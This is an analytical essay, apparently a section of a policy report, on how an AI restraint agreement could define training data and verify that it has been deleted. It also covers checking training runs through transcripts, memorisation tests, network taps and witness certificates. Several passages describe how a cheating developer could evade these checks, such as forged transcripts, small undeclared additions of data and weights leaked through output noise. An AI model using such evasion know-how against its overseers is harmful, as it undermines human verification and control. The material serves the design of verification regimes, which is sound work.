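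The scheme's wording is still a problem, because each level from 1 to 4 covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American policies on dangerous research for using the same phrase, which they say leaves too much to the judgement of individual scientists. They expect the board to replace the phrase with objective rules. They also assume that a model needs data closely related to an ability to acquire it, and concede that the levels would need revision if models could learn the same things from large amounts of ordinary sequence data.

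That assumption is much weaker for general text. A model of viruses needs data on viruses, but a language model's general ability does not come from any single subject. If an agreement listed virology and AI research, a company could remove both from its corpus and still rebuild a model about as good at law, accounting and most programming. The agreement would also not cover the 1,000 reasoning examples if they were about mathematics, and adding mathematics to the list would cover school textbooks.

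Gupta and colleagues describe a further difficulty, which they call derivation. A model can combine harmless facts from several sources into something that none of them contains. For example, it could work out how to build a toy rocket from a basic physics textbook and a basic chemistry textbook. A filter that checks documents one at a time would pass both textbooks.

The biological scheme has two other advantages that a limit on general text would lack. First, good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a post about a report by the American National Academies. Producing more takes laboratories and experts. Second, Bloomfield and colleagues would regulate only newly created data, so nobody would have to recall copies already in circulation. A limit on what a state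 could use to rebuild frontier AI, however, would have to cover data that already exist.

A rule that restricts data by subject could still be a useful addition to a restraint agreement, since it might keep a rebuilt model from being good at designing viruses, but it would do little to delay the rebuilding. The idea of levels might be more useful to such an agreement than the choice of subjects. Public web text could be at level 0, private crawls at a level that requires a declaration, and a deleted model's reasoning traces at the top level.

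### Origin

A definition by origin would cover text written by a model above the agreed ceiling. It targets the datasets that would be hardest to replace after a long halt, and it would cover the 1,000 reasoning examples regardless of their size.

It also covers some material that hardly matters. The library and the search company have many pages that people wrote with AI help, and detectors usually can't reliably distinguish a banned model's text from a permitted one's. The frontier model wrote half of every conversation in the insurer's logs, but its short answers about claims and premiums would be of very little use for training a new model.

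Negotiators could limit the rule to outputs that include the model's full reasoning, which would remove most of these cases. Developers hold most of those outputs, since customers often see only a summary. The rule would then not cover short answers, some of which are valuable, but an insurer would no longer have to search its records.

The larger gap is that everything people made would be exempt, including private crawls, experts' worked answers, human preference data and most of the contents of a training environment. The filter model would also be exempt, even if it had learned its task from a frontier model's ratings, because it contains none of that model's text.

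A company could easily get around the rule by having a permitted model reword every reasoning trace. The permitted model would then be the author, even though the steps of the reasoning were the same. The agreement would therefore need to cover anything derived from a banned model's output and define how far derivation extends. If a small model learns from a frontier model's traces and then writes some of its own, those are also derived from the frontier model. Developers have trained many public models on the outputs of stronger ones, so a strict rule could cover much of the world's synthetic data. Covering only the first step of derivation would be more practical, but a company could avoid that rule by adding a second step.

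### Function

The last definition covers anything someone made to train a frontier model, including corpora, filters, preference data, training environments and records of experiments. It gives the right answer in the four clear cases and doesn't cover the search index. It is also the only one of the five that covers the filter model, which many people wouldn't call a dataset.

A definition based on a dataset's purpose would be hard to apply, because a file doesn't show what its owner made it for. The tests in a software environment are often ones that the program's maintainers wrote for their own use. A search company might train a classifier to rank pages and find that it also selects good pretraining text. A state could give its corpus to a national library and call it a research collection. The agreement could instead cover anything that a developer had *used* to train a frontier model.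 That would include the relabelled corpus, but also Wikipedia and Common Crawl.

Scher and colleagues say that AI chips also have no clear line separating them from other chips, and their draft avoids the question by counting the computing power of any cluster that its owner could set up for AI. Data have no such common measure. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by the purpose for which someone holds the chemical, because many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, and it also lists substances that need closer control. An agreement on data could likewise combine a general definition with a list of particular corpora, filters and environments. The companies would have to supply the list, since nobody else knows what they have.

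It would also help to say whose data the rule covers. If the definition applied only to companies that have trained frontier models and to anyone who received data from them, the library and the insurer would not need an exemption. If one of those companies gave its corpus to a library, that would count as a transfer, which the agreement could forbid or require the parties to report, much as the American rule does for personal data. This works less well for a company like Google, which has both a search engine and a frontier laboratory, because it could move its search index to the laboratory without any transfer that an outsider would notice.

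A definition based on function, limited to named developers and with a special clause for reasoning traces, seems the most promising of these options. It would be less precise than a FLOP limit and would depend heavily on honest declarations.

### Data or chips as the point of control

The value of negotiating such a definition depends partly on whether chip controls would be enough on their own. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for controlling chips. Large clusters are easy to detect, governments can deny people access to them, the hardware can be counted, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. Data and algorithms lack most of these properties because people can copy and share them at almost no cost.

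Scher and colleagues note that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan has about 90% of the market for manufacturing them. They write that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, each of which draws about as much power as an average American home. The agencies might or might not find 1,000, and fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The draft would place clusters above 10,000 under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the smallest clusters it covers within two years.

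Unlike chips, data can also be copied, so a company that surrenders a hard drive may still have the data that was on it.

Gupta and colleagues argue the opposite, that danger comes from the combination of a model and its data, which limits on FLOP or parameters miss. A model with trillions of parameters might never learn to design a chemical weapon if it were trained only on Shakespeare. They point out that American and European rules set different thresholds, 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP, and that better methods keep reducing the computation a given result requires. In one image task, a model with 170 million parameters outscored one with 3 billion, 81.7 to 73.4. Many countries also already have laws on particular kinds of data, such as classified documents and images of child abuse, and regulators could extend these laws to training.

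These arguments support controls on particular dangerous data more than a limit on corpora in general. The small image model did better at one narrow task, and nobody has made a small specialised model that can do everything a frontier model can. The laws that Gupta and colleagues want to build on also concern material that is easy to name, whereas the web pages, code and mathematics in a frontier corpus are legal almost everywhere.

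In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (2024), Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur agree with much of the case for chip controls, including that data are easy to copy, often hard to keep from others and increasingly easy to synthesise. They still think governments neglect data, and they propose measures such as mandatory reports on datasets, better dataset security and identity checks on data vendors' customers. Most of these measures would help a government monitor developers and keep dangerous data from spreading, but none would remove data a state has already stored.

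Events since 2024 have weakened both cases somewhat. Chips have proved harder to exclude people from than the theory suggests, since Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They have also become a less complete measure of capability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, model a developer who never spends more than $1,000 on training and compare it with a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. Better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms multiply its effect by 2.8. The small developer's effective computation therefore grows by

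1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 3.9 times a year

and the leader's by about 14 times. But each tenfold increase removes only about 30% of the error that training can still remove, so extra computation helps the leader less and less. With these numbers, the leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. The paper concludes that limits on computation may not be enough, and names data and algorithms among the other things governments could regulate.

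The result is less worrying for a strict halt than for a loose one. MIRI's draft bans research into better chips and algorithms, the two things that let the small developer catch up. The model also assumes that all developers train on the same kind of text. If the leader has data that others can't get, its advantage could last longer. The paper leaves open what happens once models learn from reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

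The case for controlling data may also be weaker than it was in 2024, when Gupta and colleagues assumed that methods for shrinking a dataset without losing its value were still some way off. They said their argument would need reconsidering if that changed, and the experiments with about a thousand reasoning examples followed within months. For a state that starts from a strong public model, the valuable private data may already be small enough to email.

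AI companies now buy experts' answers and training environments from a few large suppliers, and a government could inspect those suppliers' contracts and sales much as it could inspect a chip maker's. That would be a practical way to limit new data of this kind during a halt, but it wouldn't affect the answers and environments that the companies had already bought.

Chips therefore remain the better point of control for large training runs. Data controls would matter most for small runs, such as training a public model on saved reasoning traces with 16 undeclared H100s. A chip register would not reveal that project, so inspectors would have to look for the data itself, a file of a few megabytes or gigabytes.

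## Whether destruction of datasets can be verified

Suppose an agreement required a company to destroy its corpus, and an inspector watched the staff wipe the two hard drives that held it. The inspector would know that those drives were empty, but not whether someone had copied them beforehand. To be sure that no copy survived, the inspector would have to search every storage device in the world, without a register of where they are.

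A search can find a surviving copy of a dataset, but it can't prove that every copy has been destroyed. Inspectors can verify that a particular device is empty. To learn whether there are copies elsewhere, they depend on records and on people who know about hidden copies.

### Proving that one device is empty

A proof of secure erasure is a procedure by which a device convinces a verifier that it has erased its memory. Perito and Tsudik introduced the first one that needs only software in 2010, according to the survey in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025). It works by filling the memory:

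1. The verifier generates random data exactly as large as the device's writable memory.
2. The device receives all of the data, and has to overwrite everything else to store them.
3. The device sends the data back, and the verifier compares them with the original.

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines erasure as secure if, at some step of every successful run of the protocol, the device's whole writable memory matches data that the verifier holds.

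The method works because nobody can compress random data. A device that secretly keeps *k* bits of its old contents has no room for *k* bits of the new data, and must guess them when it answers. The chance of guessing correctly is 2^−*k*, or about one in 10^24 if the device keeps only ten bytes.

For a 30-terabyte hard drive that writes 250 megabytes a second, filling the drive takes about 33 hours and reading it back takes as long again. The verifier could save time by checking only some blocks, chosen at random. If the drive has kept a fraction *f* of its old data, the chance that *m* checks all miss the gap is

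(1 − *f*)^*m*

If 1% of the old data remained on a drive, 1,000 random checks would miss it only about 0.004% of the time. But a thousand saved reasoning traces take up about 20 megabytes, and 1,000 checks would miss that amount of data more than 99.9% of the time. To rule out remnants that small, the verifier would have to read back the whole drive.

Sending 30 terabytes to every drive is also slow. In 2011 Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs found a way to send only a short random number. The device uses it to calculate a table that fills its memory, and the verifier then asks for entries from the table. They designed the calculation so that a device that hasn't stored the table can't answer correctly.

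All of these methods can fail if the device has outside help, because it can keep its old data and pass the verifier's questions to another computer that gives the right answers. Most designers have therefore assumed that the device is cut off from all others during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three procedures that work without full isolation. They time the answers, so that help relayed from farther away arrives too late.

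Even a perfect result applies only to the tested device. Timing rules meant to detect another computer helping with the answers would not reveal a copy of the dataset stored on that computer. The research also mostly concerns small devices, such as sensors. In a data centre, inspectors would have to repeat the test on thousands of drives and know the true capacity of each.

### Quantum certified deletion

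Quantum physics offers a stronger guarantee for a narrower case. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, describe a way to prove that the recipient of an encrypted message has given it up for good. They compare this to returning a locked safe. A recipient who returns the safe without ever having had the key can't read what is inside, even if they find the key later. The comparison fails for an ordinary encrypted file, because the recipient can return the file and keep a copy.

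The scheme prevents copying by putting part of the encrypted message into quantum particles. The sender encodes a random bit in each particle in one of two ways and keeps the choice secret. Reading a particle the way it was encoded reveals the bit, but reading it the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit. Nobody can perfectly copy a particle in an unknown state, so a reader can't try both ways on separate copies.

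The sender uses the bits encoded in the first way to scramble the message and keeps the others as a check. To delete the message, the recipient reads every particle in the second way and reports the results, which the sender compares with the check bits. A recipient who had read all the particles in the first way would have to guess each check bit, and the chance of guessing 100 of them correctly is 1 in 2^100. A correct report shows that the recipient has destroyed the bits needed to unscramble the message.

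In the original scheme, the sender needed quantum equipment too. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) removed that requirement for one type of encryption, though under strong assumptions. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) extends this to many types and assumes only that a well-studied mathematical problem is hard even for quantum computers. The sender can upload the data with an ordinary computer, but the recipient must still hold them in a quantum state, and the proof of deletion covers only that state.

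Certified deletion can't verify that a company has destroyed a corpus it already has as ordinary files. It works only if the data were in quantum form before the holder could copy them and the holder has never had the key. A company has to read its corpus to train on it, and it can copy whatever it can read. At most, the technique might one day suit a neutral body that stored a sealed archive without the key and later had to prove that it had deleted it.

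### Deletion that companies promised or regulators ordered

Facebook once accepted a promise of deletion that turned out to be false. In 2014 an academic used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and passed data on tens of millions of them to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. After a newspaper exposed this in December 2015, Facebook told both to delete the data, and both assured it that they had. Facebook didn't inspect their computers. About two years later, in March 2018, the former Cambridge Analytica employee Christopher Wylie went to the press, and *The New York Times* reported that copies still existed and said it had seen some of the raw data.

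The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Cambridge Analytica in 2019 to delete any algorithms it had built from the data, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. By then the company was insolvent. The commission used the same remedy in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo app whose developers had trained face recognition on users' pictures. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Everalbum had 90 days to destroy every model developed even partly from those pictures, and reported to the FTC in January 2022 that it had done so.

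This report was the company's own statement, not the result of an inspection, so Mintz seems to go too far in taking it as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The report is still more credible than a promise to Facebook, because a false statement to the FTC can bring heavy penalties.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a company may not know whether it has deleted a dataset. In 2018 an employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, according to the federal judge's *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026). Authors sued OpenAI in September 2023, and its lawyer told them about the deletion in a March 2024 letter. The lawyer also wrote that OpenAI was looking for copies but had not yet found any (quoted on the legal blog ChatGPT Is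 Eating the World, 2025).

OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both datasets, though the authors contend they are incomplete. A certificate of destruction signed in 2022 could therefore have been wrong even if the signer was honest. Large companies keep backups and working copies in many places, and OpenAI looked hard for these copies only because of a lawsuit.

The authors suing OpenAI also tried to find out why it had deleted the datasets. The company first gave "non-use" as the reason, then withdrew it and claimed that its discussions with lawyers were confidential. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the lawyers' messages. According to ArcaMax, she noted that OpenAI said it had never deleted any other training datasets. Stein set the order aside in February 2026 because OpenAI had not revealed any legal advice and so had not given up its right to keep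 that advice secret.

Dataset names can also mislead an outsider. *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's staff called the datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" internally and changed the names for the published paper on GPT-3. In a related case, newspapers asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets, according to Copyhype (2026). OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' cases. The dispute has run for three years in a court that can compel documents and question staff under oath, and an international inspector would probably have less power.

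Anthropic's settlement with book authors is more explicit. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires the company to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy, within 30 days of final judgment, all the files it downloaded from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies. The company must then certify this in writing to the authors' lawyers. The court entered judgment on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), so the period ended on 19 August. The clause doesn't provide for an inspection, although the court kept the power to enforce it.

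The clause lets Anthropic keep its scanned copies of the same books, so much of the text can survive the destruction of the pirated files. It also names only two sites, while a co-founder had downloaded 196,640 books from a third collection, Books3, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). One author asked for the deletion of Anthropic's models as well, but the court refused in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) because this went beyond the settlement.

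Anthropic may also keep files it has a legal duty to preserve. This exception could matter because about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have sued separately, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World points out that American judges have taken conflicting views on keeping data. One faulted Anthropic for keeping pirated books permanently, while Wang thought OpenAI's deletion could be evidence of deliberate infringement. A restraint agreement would have to override such duties to preserve evidence, or companies would have a lawful reason to keep copies.

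### What happened to nuclear documents

Nuclear disarmament offers longer experience with states that had given up a weapon and still had the papers. The table gives four cases.

| Documents | What happened to them | How the truth came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's bomb designs | The government shredded them | The president announced it | 20 months after the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
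| Iraq's main weapons archive | Officials hid it from UN inspectors | The man who had run the programmes defected | 4 years |
| Iraq's centrifuge designs | A scientist buried them in his garden | He handed them over after the 2003 invasion | 12 years |
| Iran's archive on bomb design | Officials moved it to a warehouse in Tehran | Israeli agents stole it | About 14 years after the programme ended |

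South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and President de Klerk revealed them in March 1993. South Africa had shredded the bomb designs, which made the programme's history harder to check, but the enrichment plant's operating records survived. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used these records to estimate how much weapons uranium the plant had made, and compared this with the amount South Africa declared. They found no sign that any was missing.

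Inspectors can't account for data the way they account for uranium. If an official diverts a kilogram of uranium to a secret store, the declared stock is a kilogram short, but copying a dataset leaves no shortfall. For the same reason, the IAEA could account for South Africa's uranium but couldn't rule out that an engineer had kept a copy of a design.

Inspectors in Iraq found some of the country's nuclear documents quickly. In September 1991 they took papers on bomb design from a building in Baghdad, and Iraqi soldiers then held the inspectors in a car park for four days. The government kept hiding the rest. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraqi officials led inspectors to his chicken farm, where boxes held more than half a million pages. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its missiles but kept the blueprints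 and the moulds for making them. A state that deleted its AI models but kept the training data would raise a very similar concern.

Iraq also shows what can happen when a state destroys something but can't prove it. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons and kept poor records. Inspectors spent years trying to confirm this from fragments and interviews. Suspicion that the weapons still existed helped bring about the 2003 war, after which American investigators found no stockpiles.

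The IAEA had closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work in December 2015, more than two years before Israel revealed the archive. The agents had taken 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs, which weighed about half a tonne. Iran called the papers forgeries, but inspectors later found traces of processed uranium at several places Israel had pointed to. Two drives holding a corpus would weigh less than two kilograms and be much easier to hide.

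In most of these cases, an insider or a foreign intelligence service revealed the truth, and routine inspection played only a small part. The table probably understates how long discovery takes, because it can't include archives that nobody has found.

### What inspectors could still use

Verification would naturally start with a declared inventory. Each company would list its datasets with their sizes, sources, suppliers and storage locations, and give inspectors a fingerprint of each file. Inspectors could compare the list with purchase records, storage bills and staff interviews. The company would erase the files only after these checks, with inspectors present. South Africa and Iraq both destroyed weapons before accounting for them, which left inspectors with less to check.

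The inventory would be more reliable if companies could correct it without punishment. Given OpenAI's experience, some honest companies would probably find an old backup months after certifying that everything was gone. If reporting it led to sanctions, they would be tempted to keep quiet, and inspectors couldn't distinguish them from companies that had hidden data deliberately.

MIRI's draft treaty has rules that would help with interviews, though MIRI wrote them for banned research and hidden chips. In the version on the book's website, *Article IX* lets inspectors interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The number of people might be manageable. A note to the article cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for general AI, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop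 a frontier model with a very large computing budget. Inspectors could interview all of them every year. Many more people work with the data at a frontier company, but those who designed the pipeline are probably among the first a secret project would try to recruit.

*Article X* would protect whistleblowers by requiring countries to offer them and their families asylum and by voiding contracts that forbid them to speak. It covers employees, contractors and suppliers who report hidden chips, undeclared data centres, prohibited training or false declarations. It doesn't mention retained datasets, but a company that left one off a compulsory inventory would have made a false declaration. An agreement covering data would therefore need the inventory partly so that whistleblowers had something definite to report.

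These protections would work less well where a government was hiding the data. An engineer in such a country would have to get a message out without being caught, and might have relatives who couldn't leave. If one country's citizens are much freer to talk than the other's, inspectors will learn more about the freer country under the same rule. American negotiators would probably raise this problem about China, and Chinese negotiators could answer that American intelligence agencies keep secrets well too.

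*Article X* also allows inspections at short notice. The treaty's executive council must approve each one by majority vote, inspectors must be given access to the site within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 a year. During the wait, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. These measures would work much better for chips than for files, because people can move files out of a building far faster.

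Intelligence agencies would have similar difficulty. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but can't show what is on its drives, and a copy on two drives in a cupboard needs no power that could reveal it. Agencies would have to recruit someone who knew about the copy, or hack a computer that held it or that officials used to discuss it. Israel's theft of the Iranian archive shows that a determined agency can succeed, but Israel first had to learn that the warehouse existed.

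### A corpus known to a few people and data known to thousands

Inspectors' chances depend heavily on how many people know that a copy exists. Suppose each of them has the same small chance *q* of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n* × *t*)

The table uses *q* = 0.5%, which is an invented figure.

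| People who know | Chance of a leak within 1 year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 150 | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the main example of Gan's model, deterring a cheat at the start of a pause takes monitoring that would produce about 0.032 findings a month. At the rate above, about 76 people would have to know about the hidden copy to reach that figure, and five people would provide less than a tenth of it. These numbers show little more than the direction of the effect, because the real chance that a person reveals the copy would differ greatly between a disgruntled employee in California and an officer in a military laboratory, and fear or loyalty can silence a whole group at once.

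A 60-terabyte corpus is close to the worst case for an inspector. Hundreds of employees would know that it had existed, but one or two people with the right access could copy it, and they and a few superiors might be the only ones who knew about the copy. Interviewing the other employees would reveal nothing, because they would believe that the company had destroyed the corpus. The nearest precedent is the Iraqi centrifuge designs, which stayed hidden for twelve years even though inspectors were searching the country for most of that time.

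Large omissions from a developer's declaration are easier to detect when thousands of contractors helped produce the data. Companies such as Mercor have contracts and payment records, and the doctors and lawyers who wrote the answers can describe what they did. If a developer declared 50,000 expert answers but its suppliers had billed it for 500,000, inspectors would notice.

However, those contractors don't know whether the developer kept the data they made. A lawyer who wrote 200 worked answers in 2026 can't tell an inspector whether a copy was still on a drive in 2030. The high figures for 3,000 people in the table therefore apply to the existence of the data. The first row applies to a copy that a few managers kept after the official destruction, as it does for the corpus.

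Wide circulation also makes it harder for even an honest developer to ensure that a dataset is destroyed. Suppliers may have their own copies, some contractors may have saved their work, and thieves may have taken more, as they may have done at Mercor. The developer could erase everything it held and truthfully certify this while much of the material survived elsewhere. Inspectors who then found copies could not tell whether the developer had cheated.

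The destruction of reasoning traces from a deleted model would be hard to verify. No contractor wrote them, so few outsiders could say how many there were, and a useful selection would fit on a memory card. Inspectors could compare the declared number with the records of the computers that generated the traces, if those records had survived. Beyond that, they would mostly have to rely on someone disclosing that copies had been kept.

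More people would learn about a hidden copy of a dataset once a state began to use it. Engineers would have to load it, run tests and train models, and some of them would realise where it had come from. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to hear about the copy when rebuilding began, but the warning might come only weeks or months before the state regained its old capability.

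## Checking how data are used instead of who holds them

Inspectors can't confirm that every copy of a dataset is gone, so an agreement could leave the data in place and check how companies use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors account for the use of chips, which are easier to track than datasets.

Such checks don't lengthen reconstitution time. A state that kept its corpus and then left the agreement could start training on it at once. The checks would give the other side a better chance of catching secret training early, but it would still need limits on chips or something similar to have time to react.

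### Training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how one government could check another's training runs without seeing its secrets. Shavit calls the party that has to show compliance the prover and the party that checks the verifier.

For every run, the prover saves a training transcript, which contains the data in the order they were used, the settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights from intermediate points in the run). The prover then gives the verifier a hash of each part. This hash commitment doesn't reveal a file's content, but it fixes that content because the prover can't later find a different file with the same hash.

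Built-in software on each chip would hash the weights in its memory at random moments, to connect the transcripts to real chips. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask the prover for the transcript that accounts for each one. They would then re-run a few short stretches of the training. For each stretch, they would start from one checkpoint, train on the listed data and check whether the resulting weights were close to the next checkpoint. The match is never perfect, because the hardware introduces small random differences. The re-runs would happen on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the verifier would never see the data.

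The number of inspectors would be manageable for large runs. Shavit estimates that, in a world with 10 million AI chips, a verifier would need 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. That would take 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. A run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty would be much harder to catch, because the number of inspections needed is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the run.

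Shavit left one large problem unsolved. A prover that had trained on forbidden data might invent a false transcript that ends in the same weights, possibly using more computation than the original run.

### Proving which data went into a model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the data part of this problem. The first tool it describes makes it hard to invent a dataset after training. The prover hashes every document, combines the hashes, and uses the result to generate both the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing a single character in one document produces a completely different order. A forger would need to know the intermediate weights to design false data that lead to the right final weights, but the intermediate weights depend on the data.

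The second tool uses a short-lived kind of memorisation. A model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it, and the effect then fades. For any document and checkpoint, the verifier calculates

memorisation = average loss on unseen documents − loss on this document

where the loss is the model's error in predicting the text. In an honest transcript, the value jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document. Applying these tests to 1% of the documents takes about 1.3% of the computation of the original run, not counting any stretches that the verifier re-runs.

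Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on public models with up to 1 billion parameters. They caught transcripts that joined two different runs and transcripts with invented checkpoints. Extra data that the prover had left out of the transcript were harder to detect, because a verifier can't test for documents it doesn't know about. Re-running the affected stretch of training exposed these data, even when they were code that added only 5% to that stretch. But the verifier has to choose the right stretch, and Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few stretches would go undetected.

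The method also requires all the data to exist before training starts. It therefore can't be applied to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training material as it goes, and which gives current models much of their capability. *OVIG* (2026) points out two more weaknesses of this family of methods. Fast modern training is hard to repeat exactly, and a prover can pass memorisation tests while departing from the declared training in other ways.

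### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

A verified transcript shows only that a declared run was reported honestly. Inspectors also need to know that the declared runs account for everything the chips did, and that there are no hidden chips. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check this: security features inside chips, devices on network cables, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They think the methods that rely on people could start soon, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until much more research is done. All six are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

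MIRI's plan, described by Cankaya in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, would install network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable. The taps would hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers and send only the hashes to the verifier. The prover would receive the same signal through an optical splitter, and could confirm that nothing but hashes gets out.

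The prover keeps the traffic itself. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover must feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers in its own building. The set contains three computer systems: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each repeats the original calculation, and no result leaves the room unless all three agree. If 3,000 such checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false.

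This could work quite well against a hidden corpus. A company can keep 60 terabytes in a cupboard, but loading them into a monitored cluster would create hashes that it would later have to explain. Inspectors would first have to deal with the storage already in the cluster, since a corpus stored there from the start would never pass a tap. Cankaya suggests filling that storage with random data, much as in the erasure tests for single devices.

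The system is still mostly a design. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe in detail a tap on a data centre's outside connection, but the design still needs testing. They also calculate how much data a cheating prover could hide in the small random variations of a model's answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the model's computations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

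In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart thought that most verification methods needed years of research, and called computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists proofs of training among the methods that need research. As a fallback, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off chips if inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing.

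### Checking a run while it happens

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the check into the training run. A program next to the training software records a short fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, along with hashes of the data. After recording these, it randomly chooses whether to repeat the update and compare the results. The trainer can't cheat only on the updates that won't be repeated, because it has to commit to each update before learning whether the program will repeat it. The output is a certificate, a chain of signed records that a verifier can check without repeating the training.

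Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters and repeated 1% of the updates. Certification made training the 2-billion-parameter model take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. They measured this with the model split across two processors, which is favourable because some of the extra work is done while the processors exchange data. The slowdown for a frontier model on thousands of chips is unknown.

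What a certificate can establish depends on the verifier's access. With the model and the training data, a verifier can confirm that a given text was or wasn't used. With only the finished weights, it can confirm that a given text wasn't used, but it can't check the training data as a whole. The search matches identical runs of tokens, so it would presumably miss a reworded copy of a forbidden reasoning trace.

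If *k* updates are false, the chance that the program repeats at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^*k*

If a company secretly added 800,000 reasoning traces, or 4 billion tokens, to a training run that processes 8.4 million tokens per update, it would need about 480 false updates, and the program would catch it 99% of the time. A thousand traces would fit into a single update and have a 1% chance of being discovered, but they would teach the model very little.

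The larger weakness is the recording program. It runs on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't forge or alter it. Its main protection is code that is deliberately hard to read. That may be good enough for a public leaderboard of research models, which is what they built, but a government with skilled hackers would probably defeat it. They describe a stronger version that uses cryptographic proofs, but chose the weaker one because it is faster. A certificate covers only the run that produced it, so a secret run on other chips would have no certificate.

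### How deletion would interfere with the checks

Most of these schemes stop working if the prover deletes its data. Shavit's inspectors need the transcript until they have examined it, and the memorisation test can't be run without the documents. Under Cankaya and colleagues' plan, the prover has to store everything the taps hash for as long as the agreement requires, and it fails the check if it can't produce the data behind a hash. If the same agreement ordered the deletion of training data, companies could not obey both rules, and a company that was cheating could blame the deletion rule for its missing records.

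A company could still have to keep a frontier-sized corpus to prove that it had followed the rules, even if it deleted its old frontier corpora and kept only the data for new, permitted runs. MIRI's draft already lets inspectors examine the data for permitted runs, but these runs can use very large corpora, like the 17 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a run at the draft's limit.

Transcripts of old frontier runs raise a worse problem, because they contain checkpoints, and the last checkpoint is the trained model. A company that destroyed the weights of GPT-6 but kept the complete transcript of its training would still have the model. To give it up, the company would also have to delete at least the later checkpoints, and inspectors could then re-run only the early part of the training.

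*Training Witnesses* avoids much of this conflict. The program repeats updates during the run, so the company could delete the data afterwards and the verifier could still check the certificate. But the verifier has to trust software on the prover's machines. The other schemes require less of this trust but need the data to be kept.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove this choice. They show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, and a prover could produce them during training. But they are still very slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, when the processing itself normally takes less than a second. That was for running a model, and training takes about three times as much computation per token.

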